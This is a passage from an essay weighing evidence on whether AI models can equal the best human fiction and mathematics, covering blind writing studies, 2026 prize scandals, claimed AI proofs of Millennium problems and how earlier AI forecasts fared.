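Fine-tuning therefore turned the trained writers' clear preference for human prose into a modest preference for the machine's. It also removed most of the clichés and other habits that make machine prose easy to recognise. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the machine passages before fine-tuning and 3% afterwards. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words with it cost a median of $81 per author. Bland prose is probably not a deep limitation of language models if a company can mostly remove it so cheaply.

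The human passages were imitations too. Most good writers would do better in their own voice than in Rushdie's, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can beat a good writer at her best. The instructions also described the events of a real passage by the author being imitated, so the model had to write the sentences but didn't have to invent the characters or the plot. The fine-tuned models produced just 30 passages, one for each imitated author.

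A preference for a short passage is also not evidence that a model could write a lasting book. A 450-word passage can't show whether a character changes convincingly over 300 pages or whether the ending makes the beginning better. General readers barely agreed about which passage was better written, scoring about 0.1 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.67 for the trained writers after the models were fine-tuned. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that 54% of readers preferred the AI text in a blind New York Times quiz taken by more than 86,000 people, but this small majority is weak evidence of depth, even if it is good evidence of popular taste.

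### Poems, and what readers believe about them

Blind tests leave out who wrote the work, which matters to most readers. In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery had 696 people rate five poems by well-known poets and five by ChatGPT 3.5. People rated a poem lower when told that an AI had written it, whether or not that was true.

Liking a text and believing a person wrote it also go together when readers aren't told who the author is. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reanalysed the answers of the 230 participants who were told nothing about the authors, and argues that when people love a machine's work, they think a person made it. Oddi and Scardapane (2026), in *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry*, found a similar pattern when students in Tokyo read Japanese haiku. The students' ratings predicted whether they thought a person had written a haiku, but not whether that guess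 was right.

Blind ratings are the fairer test of a forecast about the quality of the work. But people know who wrote the classics they read, so a machine's poem could win every blind comparison and still not last if readers who know where it came from don't care to return to it.

Being hard to detect is even weaker evidence. *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026) reports that 16 evaluators correctly identified AI poems 45% of the time, and concludes that AI has matched human poets in style. But the same evaluators thought 57.5% of the human poems were by AI. They were bad at telling the two apart, so their guesses are little evidence of whether either set of poems was good.

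Human help can also make models seem better at writing than they are on their own. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which readers gave the highest beauty scores to AI haiku produced with a person's help.

### Longer fiction

Models show different weaknesses in long stories. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) gave 10,272 prompts to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and each model wrote one story per prompt. They derived the prompts from published human stories, so each prompt also had a human-written story. The stories averaged almost 5,000 words.

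Russell and colleagues used another model to describe each story's plot, characters, handling of time and other features. From these features alone, with style left out, a classifier separated human stories from machine ones with a score of 93.2 out of 100. The machine stories explained their themes too much and tended to have tidy plots with a single thread. The human ones had more flashbacks, and their heroes' choices were more often morally ambiguous. Editing the machine stories to improve their style made them no harder to identify.

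So the fault goes beyond clichés. But the comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the human stories came from published anthologies, whose editors had already rejected many others, while the study took whatever each model produced. A flashback also isn't a sign of quality in itself, since many great stories have one plot thread and no flashbacks.

Elkins (2026), in *The AI-Fiction Paradox*, suggests why plot is hard for models. A good turn in a story should surprise readers when it happens and seem inevitable afterwards. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy's letter shocks Elizabeth, but Austen has already planted clues about Wickham's evasiveness. A model that writes from beginning to end has to plant clues for a surprise it hasn't yet written. Researchers at Anthropic found that a model writing couplets chooses possible rhyme words before it starts a line, but a novel requires planning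 over far more than a line or two.

Models can also outline first and revise later, as novelists do, and this seems to help. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* tested a system that keeps structured notes about its characters and their world. Human readers gave its stories 84.5 out of 100, against 80.1 for a system that kept the whole story in its context window. The gap was larger for style and creativity, at 82 against 72. The comparison used only five story openings, so these numbers are suggestive at best.

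Evidence about whole books is very limited. *MultiGhostBench* (2026) includes a collection of machine-written books and describes their quality as adequate after two people read each book in a small sample. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) had models write four-chapter stories of 6,500 to 9,400 words, and dropped several models because they repeated themselves, stopped early or switched language.

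Studies of screenplays have mostly looked at scenes, but a writer who can produce good scenes may still be unable to combine them into a coherent two-hour film. *Beyond Direct Generation* (2025) had more than 20 professional screenwriters score scripts for 32 television scenes, a much better panel than most studies of fiction have had. *Comparative Study of Large Language Models on Chinese Film Script Continuation* (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, but used another model as the judge.

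### Prizes and publishers

Literary juries and publishers judge whole works with money or reputation at stake, so their decisions could be better evidence than any experiment. Several scandals in 2026 involved books that AI might have written. They reveal less about the quality of AI writing than the headlines suggested, because it is unclear in each case what the AI did.

In May, Jamir Nazir's "The Serpent in the Grove" won the Caribbean section of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, which had 7,806 entries, according to Deccan Herald's *AI writing debate*. The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize* reports that the judges called its language "sublime". Readers then accused Nazir of using AI, and the AI detector Pangram classified the whole story as machine-written, but he denied it. After an investigation, the Commonwealth Foundation said it was satisfied that he had not used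 AI and made him the overall winner, according to Prospect's *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*. His win therefore can't be counted as evidence that models can write prize-winning fiction.

In September, the Prix Goncourt removed a novel by Thélyson Orélien from its longlist. Its academy cited findings that the book was "in all likelihood, very largely the product of artificial intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *French literary prize removes novel from longlist after AI claims*. Orélien denies using AI to write it. If those findings are right, prose written largely by AI impressed the jury of France's top literary prize. Even then, outsiders would not know how much of the book Orélien had planned, selected and rewritten.

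Publishers have treated authorship as part of what they are buying. Fourteen of them bid for Jerry Falade's first crime novel, and the winner reportedly offered at least $2 million. Within six hours, he had lost his agency and the deal had been paused over rumours that he had used AI, according to PYMNTS's *The Real Question Isn’t Whether AI Wrote It*. Hachette withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl* after Pangram classified about 78% of it as AI-generated. Its author, Mia Ballard, said an acquaintance she had hired to edit it had used AI, according to The Telegraph India's *To be, or not to be*.

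Sales and output mostly measure entertainment. Russell and colleagues report that the AI detector Pangram flagged nearly 20% of a sample of 14,000 self-published novels on Amazon as largely AI-generated. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) finds that people also use models to generate a lot of fiction. A machine could probably write a bestseller long before it wrote anything readers would still want in a century. Surveyed researchers expected a machine to write a bestseller by about 2033.

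The Prix Pascal, a new French award for fiction written by language models, may produce cleaner evidence. Prospect reports that entrants must submit their prompts and describe their process, which should at least make clear how much the person did. The award won't show how the winner compares with the best human fiction unless the same jurors read both.

### Training choices or something missing

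There are two main explanations for the gap between machine fiction and the best human fiction. One is that companies have trained models as assistants, to be clear and agreeable, which are bad habits for a novelist. The fine-tuning experiment supports this explanation, as does the finding that changing the prompt makes responses more varied. Elkins adds that years ago she and a colleague fine-tuned GPT-2 and GPT-3 on single authors and could reproduce voices as distinctive as Faulkner's and Borges's over short stretches. Her group's current study of complete AI-written novels has found so far that the same model writes markedly different fiction depending on how people prompt it and organise the work. If training choices are the whole problem, a company that cared about fiction might close much of the gap within a few years.

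The other explanation is that great writers have something models lack, such as experience, intention or taste. Experience of the events described isn't always necessary. Stephen Crane wrote *The Red Badge of Courage* without having seen a battle, and many readers assumed he was a veteran. But Crane had felt fear, while a model has only read about it. Nobody knows how much that matters when a model can learn from so many good descriptions of fear.

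Intention is harder to test. *SAGE* (2026) distinguishes between literary skills that a model can reproduce from patterns and skills that require a stance towards the world, and reports that models fall short on the second kind. This is weak evidence because a language model did the judging. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the trained writers after the writers learned that they had preferred machine-written passages. Many of them then defined good writing less by the quality of the prose and more by the writer's process and intention. Process and intention may be good reasons to value human books. But no text could count against a definition based on them, so it can't help forecast the quality of the text unless the missing intention makes a difference that readers can find on the page.

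Taste matters because a model writing novels alone has to choose among its own drafts. If masterpieces are rare, even rejecting 99% of ordinary drafts is not nearly good enough. Suppose one draft in 1,000 is a masterpiece, and the model's judgement passes 90% of masterpieces and 1% of everything else. Out of 1,000 drafts, it would pass about ten ordinary ones and probably the masterpiece, so a draft it passed would have only about a one-in-12 chance of being great.

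For prose style, the evidence clearly favours the first explanation, since an inexpensive change in training removed most of the problem. For plot and theme, it doesn't yet favour either explanation. The weaknesses that Russell and colleagues found remained when the style changed, but they tested models with the usual training, and nobody has shown what training on the structure of whole novels would do.

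An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing the training and leaving everything else alone. Researchers would start with one pretrained model and train a second version of it for fiction, using expert readers' judgements of whole books and rewarding variety. The model would choose its own subjects, write 20 novels and submit the one it thought best, with no human help. Jurors would compare that novel with recent prize finalists, in the same kind of blind reading that could settle the Marcus–Brundage bet, and read the best books again a few years later. The possible results would point in different directions:

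- If the model's chosen novel ranked with the finalists and held up on rereading, the gap came from training choices.
- If a human editor could find a novel that good among the 20 but the model had submitted a worse one, the model lacked taste.
- If the model wrote superb chapters from a human novelist's plan, but its own novels kept losing through several rounds of better training, it would be much more likely that experience or intention really matters.

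## Whether models can produce original ideas in mathematics and science

In mathematics, unlike in fiction, good work can be told from bad easily and reliably. Between May and November 2026, language models settled problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve for decades. These results are the best evidence so far that models can equal the best human work in at least one field. Their originality is harder to judge, because correct proofs differ greatly in how much originality they need.

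Solving a problem that has already been solved takes the least originality. Settling an open problem takes more, since nobody knows which methods will work or even whether the statement is true. Choosing a fruitful question takes judgement about what is worth knowing. Inventing a concept that reorganises a field is the rarest achievement. For example, nobody could subtract three from two before someone thought of negative numbers. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) repeats an old saying among mathematicians that gives a similar ranking, in which good mathematicians prove theorems, great ones make conjectures, and the greatest write definitions. The order is only rough, because some open problems may need a new concept.

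### Problems with known answers

When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%. Epoch AI had corrected many faulty problems in between, so the scores aren't quite comparable, but the corrections can't explain a difference that large.

When someone sets such a problem, the solver knows that an answer exists and that existing methods can reach it. The answer also has to be short enough for a program to check, so a model can sometimes guess it from a pattern without proving it.

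A challenge called First Proof removed the last of these advantages. Its ten problems required complete proofs in specialised areas, and experts have to read such proofs to judge them. The experts who set the problems had already solved them, though at least a couple had been open for years before that. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten in February.

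Open problems were still much harder for Astra. Epoch AI gave it 68 open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and it solved two on a fixed budget. Most mathematicians have never solved one of his problems. OpenAI's unreleased models have done far better with more computation. In May, one of them disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It was the first time a language model had resolved even a somewhat famous problem, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

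### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, which they treat as perfectly continuous rather than made of molecules. For a fluid with a density of 1 that cannot be squeezed into a smaller volume, the main equation is

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + ν∇²*u* + *f*.

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point and time, and the left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. The right side represents the things that push it: differences in the pressure *p*, friction within the fluid (ν is its viscosity), and any outside force *f*, such as stirring.

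Engineers use these equations to design aircraft, but for about 90 years nobody knew whether they could break down. A breakdown would mean that a fluid that starts out moving smoothly reaches infinite speed somewhere within a finite time. Friction tends to smooth out the motion, but small whirls can strengthen themselves.

The total energy is finite, but that doesn't rule out infinite speed. If a whirl shrinks to half its size in every direction and its speed doubles, its energy falls by half, because it contains only an eighth as much fluid. A whirl could do this over and over without running out of energy. If each halving took a quarter as long as the one before, infinitely many of them would fit into a finite time.

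The Clay Mathematics Institute made the Navier–Stokes problem one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, with a $1 million prize for each. Two of the four ways to win require proving that a fluid's motion always stays smooth, and the other two require showing that it can break down, with an outside force allowed. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI claimed both versions of the breakdown in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. In the proposed solution, a smooth force sets a fluid moving from rest. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a long, thin shape, and the fluid's speed grows without limit.

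The problem is hard even with a force. Anyone can write down a flow whose speed becomes infinite, then rearrange the equation to find the force that would produce it, but that force will usually become infinite too, which isn't allowed. The acceleration, pressure and friction terms all have to become enormous and still cancel so precisely that the force left over is smooth.

#### Who had the ideas

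OpenAI's staff chose the problem after hearing a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They gave different versions of it to separate groups of agents, and the group that succeeded had around 10,000 agents working at once. Nearly 100 other agents had already settled a related question about fluids without friction, so the staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to this one and gave them that result. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to share each group's most useful insights with the others. The agents had a proof after 88 hours and about 130 billion tokens. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates the cost at $6–10 million.

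So people did a lot of directing, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention anyone supplying a mathematical idea during those 88 hours. The main idea came from earlier work by Luis Martínez-Zoroa and his adviser, Diego Córdoba. In his 2021 doctoral dissertation, Martínez-Zoroa gave up the computer simulations that most people in the area relied on. He and Córdoba instead built an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, that together become infinite. By 2023 they had made this work for a version of the equations without friction, but the force they needed wasn't smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that the remaining step was to make the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

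Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the same step with AI tools, including OpenAI's. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI's researchers or agents learned of their approach, which OpenAI denies. The company first said it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said an internal investigation had confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

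Whoever is right, the agents finished an approach that two people had invented and others were close to finishing. That is still a great achievement, since experts had been trying to do the same. But Martínez-Zoroa's decision to abandon the usual methods was probably more original.

### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results in fields from number theory to statistical physics. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the best-known claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for computers to solve certain problems even approximately, and an answer to a 1940s question about infinite-dimensional algebra.

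These results involved much less human direction than the Navier–Stokes proof. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and that most of the results came from one fixed procedure, which used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. A few needed special treatment, including the strongest result on prime numbers. OpenAI did not publish its prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much help they contained.

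If each group of results solves one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems it received. A mathematician who solved one open problem in eleven would be extraordinary, but the comparison depends on which problems OpenAI chose. Many problems remain open because few people have worked on them. Solutions to the famous ones are better evidence, because many good mathematicians had tried to solve them.

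Another of OpenAI's results, announced on 26 October, concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The Millennium problem requires showing that the theory makes mathematical sense and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI's model did only the first, by extending techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint in *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that ten people like Balaban would probably have finished the job by the 1990s, implying that it had needed more labour rather than a new idea.

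A model that can do the work of ten mathematicians like Balaban is very valuable, and fields with many promising but exhausting research programmes may now advance quickly. But such a model would not necessarily have started Balaban's programme.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The strongest candidate for something new came on 20 November, when Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. It concerns the zeta function, which for large enough *s* is the infinite sum

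ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the zeta function to complex numbers, which have two parts and correspond to points on a plane. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, every point where the function equals zero has a first part (the "real part") of exactly one half.

These zeros determine how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and Carl Friedrich Gauss's formula gives about 78,627, according to Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*. If every zero's real part is at most β, the error for primes below *x* is at most about *x*ᵝ, ignoring smaller factors. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts claimed that β is at most 7/8. For *x* equal to 10¹⁶, that allows an error of around 100 trillion, compared with about 100 million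 for Riemann's value of one half.

Alpöge, an expert number theorist, spent months on the proof with Claude. He chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied several key steps, including the right length for a chain of mathematical transformations. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge admits he isn't an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his own summary of them might make no sense. So neither can take all the credit, and nobody knows whether Claude would have found the approach alone.

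In March, Terence Tao said many mathematicians were fairly sure that a proof would require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Either the proof contains one of these, or the problem required less originality than experts believed.

Early opinions don't settle whether models can produce original ideas in mathematics. Jonathan Keating of Oxford found that OpenAI's October result on the zeta function combined many familiar ideas that people had considered but never managed to put together. He told Hindustan Times, in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, that at first glance the November proof seemed to use "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard thought it too early to say how much of the proof was conceptual and how much used existing techniques.

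### What mathematicians have checked

Confidence in these results comes mainly from Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement is the right one, as with the formalising task in the Marcus–Brundage bet. The table is current to early December 2026.

| Claim | Main human contribution | State of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI) | An earlier method, the choice of problem, and passing ideas between groups of agents | The Lean proof passes. The Clay institute says the problem has "apparently been settled" |
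| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI) | About 4,000 problems, with help on a few results | Many have Lean proofs. OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts and revised 14 by mid-October |
| Yang–Mills theory makes mathematical sense (OpenAI) | Balaban's techniques | Five outside physicists have accepted it after comparing the Lean statement with the problem |
| Navier–Stokes without an outside force (Buckmaster and Alpöge) | Two mathematicians working with AI | Outsiders cannot fully check it without a missing data file |
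| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | The approach, and months of steering | Two Lean organisations have certified both the statement and the proof |

The Clay institute won't consider awarding a prize until a solution has been in print for at least two years.

The withdrawn manuscripts show that the results without Lean proofs may be unreliable. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 within a day of publication. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Experts need months to read a difficult proof, so the small number of errors found in the first days is weak evidence of how many remain.

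Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't match its written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code is right, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Someone who reads the written proof to judge whether its ideas are original may therefore be studying an argument that nobody has verified.

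The written proofs are also very hard to learn from. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. Claude's written account of the Riemann proof was more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge didn't publish it. Great mathematicians usually explain why something is true as well as proving it, and these proofs don't meet that standard.

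People working with AI have already made the Riemann proof easier to study. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code. McBurnett reports that another group at Anthropic cut this to about 300,000 lines, and that a mathematician at the University of Waterloo published a 265-page explanation that three AI systems wrote under his direction. Tao calls AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed", because models explain trivial points at length and interesting ones too briefly. This looks more like a habit than a lack of ability, and better training might fix it, as it largely fixed models' prose style.

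### Choosing the question

People posed almost all the problems behind these results. Riemann, Erdős and the Clay Mathematics Institute had already identified problems worth solving, and a company's staff decided which ones to try. Nobody has shown a model choosing a research programme that mathematicians then found more fruitful than their own.

One of the small exceptions is a new result about the zeta function, which Anthropic described in August. A member of staff had asked Claude to attack the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude failed but found this other result worth proving. Noticing a good theorem in a failed attempt is part of choosing questions well. But the paper, which names Claude as its author, also credits the member of staff with guiding the investigation.

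Models may be weaker at posing valuable questions partly because a question's value depends on what people do with the answer over years, which is hard to reward in training. Developers could try a substitute, such as rewarding a model for conjectures that shorten many later proofs. This would be easier in mathematics than in biology, because the later proofs can also be automated.

In other sciences, evidence about judgement is more discouraging. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions from two unpublished research papers on AI. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome. The study therefore distinguishes the ability to carry out experiments from the ability to produce research that an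 expert accepts. It covered only two papers, though, and newer models have appeared since July. People also supplied the questions, so a success wouldn't have shown that agents could choose them.

It can also be hard to tell where a model's idea came from. In September, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to the *New York Times*, a group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude may have received the important clue from that group. Anthropic's claim that Claude "helped" could still be true, but the result would be weak evidence of originality.

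The enzyme dispute resembles Buckmaster's complaint about Navier–Stokes. Scientists now routinely put unpublished ideas into AI tools, so searching the published literature is no longer enough to show that a model produced an idea first. That also requires examining what users entered and what data the developers trained the model on, which usually only the company can do.

### Inventing a concept

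Critics often say that language models only recombine known techniques. The cases above give this claim some support. The Navier–Stokes proof relied on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and the Yang–Mills proof relied on work by Balaban. Keating recognised many of the pieces in the October result on the zeta function.

The usual reply to the claim that models only recombine existing ideas is that most human discovery is recombination too. Most people would call Andrew Wiles's 1990s proof of Fermat's Last Theorem original, yet it built on earlier work. He proved part of a conjectured link between two areas of mathematics, and other people had already shown that this link would imply the theorem.

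Taken literally, the critics' claim is true of every proof. A Lean file is an arrangement of axioms, definitions and permitted steps, whether a person or a model wrote it. Recombination also doesn't limit a model very much. There are about 10¹⁵ ways to choose five techniques in order from a list of 1,000, and almost all of them are useless, so the achievement is finding the one that works. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, makes a similar point when he compares mathematics to a library that holds every possible book, in which Alpöge found the volume that contains the proof.

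But the reply doesn't cover mathematicians who invented new techniques that others then built on for decades. Martínez-Zoroa arguably did this on a small scale, and Riemann did it on a very large one when he connected the zeros of the zeta function with primes. A better version of the critics' claim is that no model has yet done the same. That was clearly right before November, at least for concepts as large as Riemann's. Whether it is still right depends on what is in the Riemann proof.

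If the proof contains a useful new concept, that concept should eventually make arguments shorter and work on problems beyond the one that prompted it. The proof is already much shorter, but removing padding could also explain that. Within ten days, a company called Axiom had extended the method to other families of numbers, which is a promising sign that the method is reusable, though Axiom's result still assumes three published theorems. If mathematicians are still teaching one of the proof's definitions in ten years, the critics will have been wrong. Alpöge expects that a simpler route will make most of his argument unnecessary. He thinks the difficulty of the problem shows that mathematicians still lack the right concepts.

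In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates writes that the proof could be his field's "Move 37" (Yates, 2026). AlphaGo, a Go program, played that move against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and experts at first took it for a mistake. People later learned from AlphaGo's style of play. But Move 37 was a new idea within the rules of Go, and a concept that reorganises a field is more like a change to the rules.

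#### Einstein's problem without Einstein's answer

Demis Hassabis has proposed training a model only on what people knew in about 1911 to see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In that theory, matter bends space and time, and objects under gravity follow the straightest available paths through them instead of being pulled by a force.

The test has a great advantage over asking today's models for new physics, because scientists already know the answer, general relativity, and how important it is. The answer can't be in the training text if the developers have dated every document correctly. General relativity was also clearly a new concept.

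Many of the ingredients of general relativity existed by 1911. Riemann had described curved spaces of any number of dimensions in 1854. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory. Einstein had realised in 1907 that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight. He had to see that these belonged together, and a friend, Marcel Grossmann, had to point him to the right mathematics. If this counts as recombination, a machine that can only recombine existing ideas could still reach the highest level of human thought.

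If a model were asked to rediscover general relativity, the result would depend heavily on the instructions. "Find a theory of gravity that fits special relativity" gives away a large part of the discovery, because choosing that problem was part of Einstein's achievement. David Hilbert came close to the same equations within months of hearing Einstein lecture on the problem in 1915. Examiners could start with no hints, then add one at a time and record how many the model needed.

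The harder problem is finding enough text. Researchers in Zurich have trained small models, called Ranke-4B, only on writing from before fixed dates, the earliest being 1913. They used about 80 billion tokens for each model, while Llama 3's developers used nearly 190 times as many. The Ranke models are for studying how people thought in the past, not for doing physics. If a model like this failed Hassabis's test, it might be because it was trained on too little text to reason well. Training it further on modern mathematics would help, but modern mathematics is full of ideas that physicists developed for relativity.

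A success would be much easier to interpret than a failure, provided that the training data contained no later text, such as a misdated book or a modern introduction to an old one. It would still be a single case, so examiners could repeat the test with other discoveries, such as quantum mechanics from the physics of 1924, and with failed theories of the same period, to see whether the model could tell a good new concept from a bad one.

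Open problems can provide a similar test without the shortage of text. Witten thinks the remaining half of the Yang–Mills problem, about massless particles, has nothing like Balaban's programme for a model to build on, and he guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". If a model found one from the problem statement alone, it would be very hard to argue that it had only finished what people had started.

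## How well earlier forecasts have done

In 2024 and 2025, many people said that other famous problems were far from being solved, and most of them turned out to be too cautious. Edward Witten may still be right that the rest of the Yang–Mills problem is "pretty far off". It would help to know whose earlier forecasts came true, but few forecasts have known outcomes, a shortage that Sarma and colleagues count among the field's main weaknesses.

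### How to score a forecast

For a yes-or-no question, the usual measure is the Brier score,

(*p* − *o*)².

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so the superforecasters score about 0.95 and the experts about 0.84, both much worse than always answering 50%.

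For a quantity, such as a benchmark score, forecasters usually give a range. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe how the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) does this with its panel. As well as a median, panelists can give a figure that they think the result has a 25% chance of falling below and another that it has a 25% chance of exceeding. A good forecaster's ranges should then contain the result about half the time. One way to reward both accuracy and precision is to compute

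*S* = (*u* − *l*) + 4*d*,

where *l* and *u* are the ends of the range and *d* is how far outside it the result falls. Suppose one person forecasts a time horizon of 5 to 9 hours and another forecasts 3 to 15. If the result is 8 hours, they score 4 and 12, and the narrow range wins. If it is 12 hours, they score 16 and 12, and the wide range wins.

One miss is weak evidence against a forecaster, because outcomes fall outside such ranges half the time even for a perfect one. Suppose a careless forecaster misses 80% of the time. A single miss then raises the odds that someone is careless by a factor of only 1.6, while ten misses in a row on unrelated questions would raise them by a factor of about 110. But questions about AI are usually related. If models improve faster than someone expected, they will probably exceed her forecasts for mathematics, programming and revenue, so ten misses may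 all result from the same mistake.

### Eighteen months of underestimates

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and a member of FRI's panel, compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had expected much slower progress than occurred, and that AI experts had made the same mistake to a lesser degree. Company leaders had been somewhat too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

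| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contest problems) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
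| Share of work tasks that AI assists | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were higher than most people's but still far too low. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert on FRI's panel expected models to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Models passed both figures in 2026.

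Todd says three of his formal forecasts fell within his ranges and two were much too slow. If he used the panel's usual ranges, two misses out of five is about what a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect. The size of the misses is more worrying than their number. He thinks he may have been too optimistic only about revenue, where he expected the leading AI companies to be taking in $225 billion a year by the end of 2026.

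Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also assumed that benchmark scores rise by a fixed number of points, when their growth is closer to multiplication. If a score doubles from 2% to 4%, the same progress starting from 10% would take it to 20%, not 12%. Todd says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

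His ranking of the groups is weaker evidence than his figures, because when progress is fast, the people who always predict fast progress rank highest, whether or not they understand the subject. The gap between experts and superforecasters is also small on most questions, and it sometimes goes the other way. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a report on the panel's second survey, superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 45% of sales of recently approved drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

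Superforecasters earned their reputation by predicting events months away, which doesn't show that they can predict a new technology decades ahead. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that they could predict events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters could predict events 60 days away, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AI systems have now matched the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but this doesn't show that they can make long-range predictions of this kind either. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says researchers still need to learn how much of this success carries over to less traditional questions.

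### The Millennium problems

The largest miss was in mathematics. Todd reports that in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median date for AI solving an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof 21 months later. If the researchers had assumed a constant yearly chance of success, a 50% chance within 30 years would imply about a 4% chance within the first 21 months. The result should therefore have surprised them a great deal, though they needn't have thought it impossible.

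FRI's panel answered a similar question in August and September 2025, a year before OpenAI's claim. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter giving more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. Todd gave 7% by December 2027, which he now calls "woefully off".

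LEAP also collected the experts' reasons. Those who gave low probabilities made several arguments:

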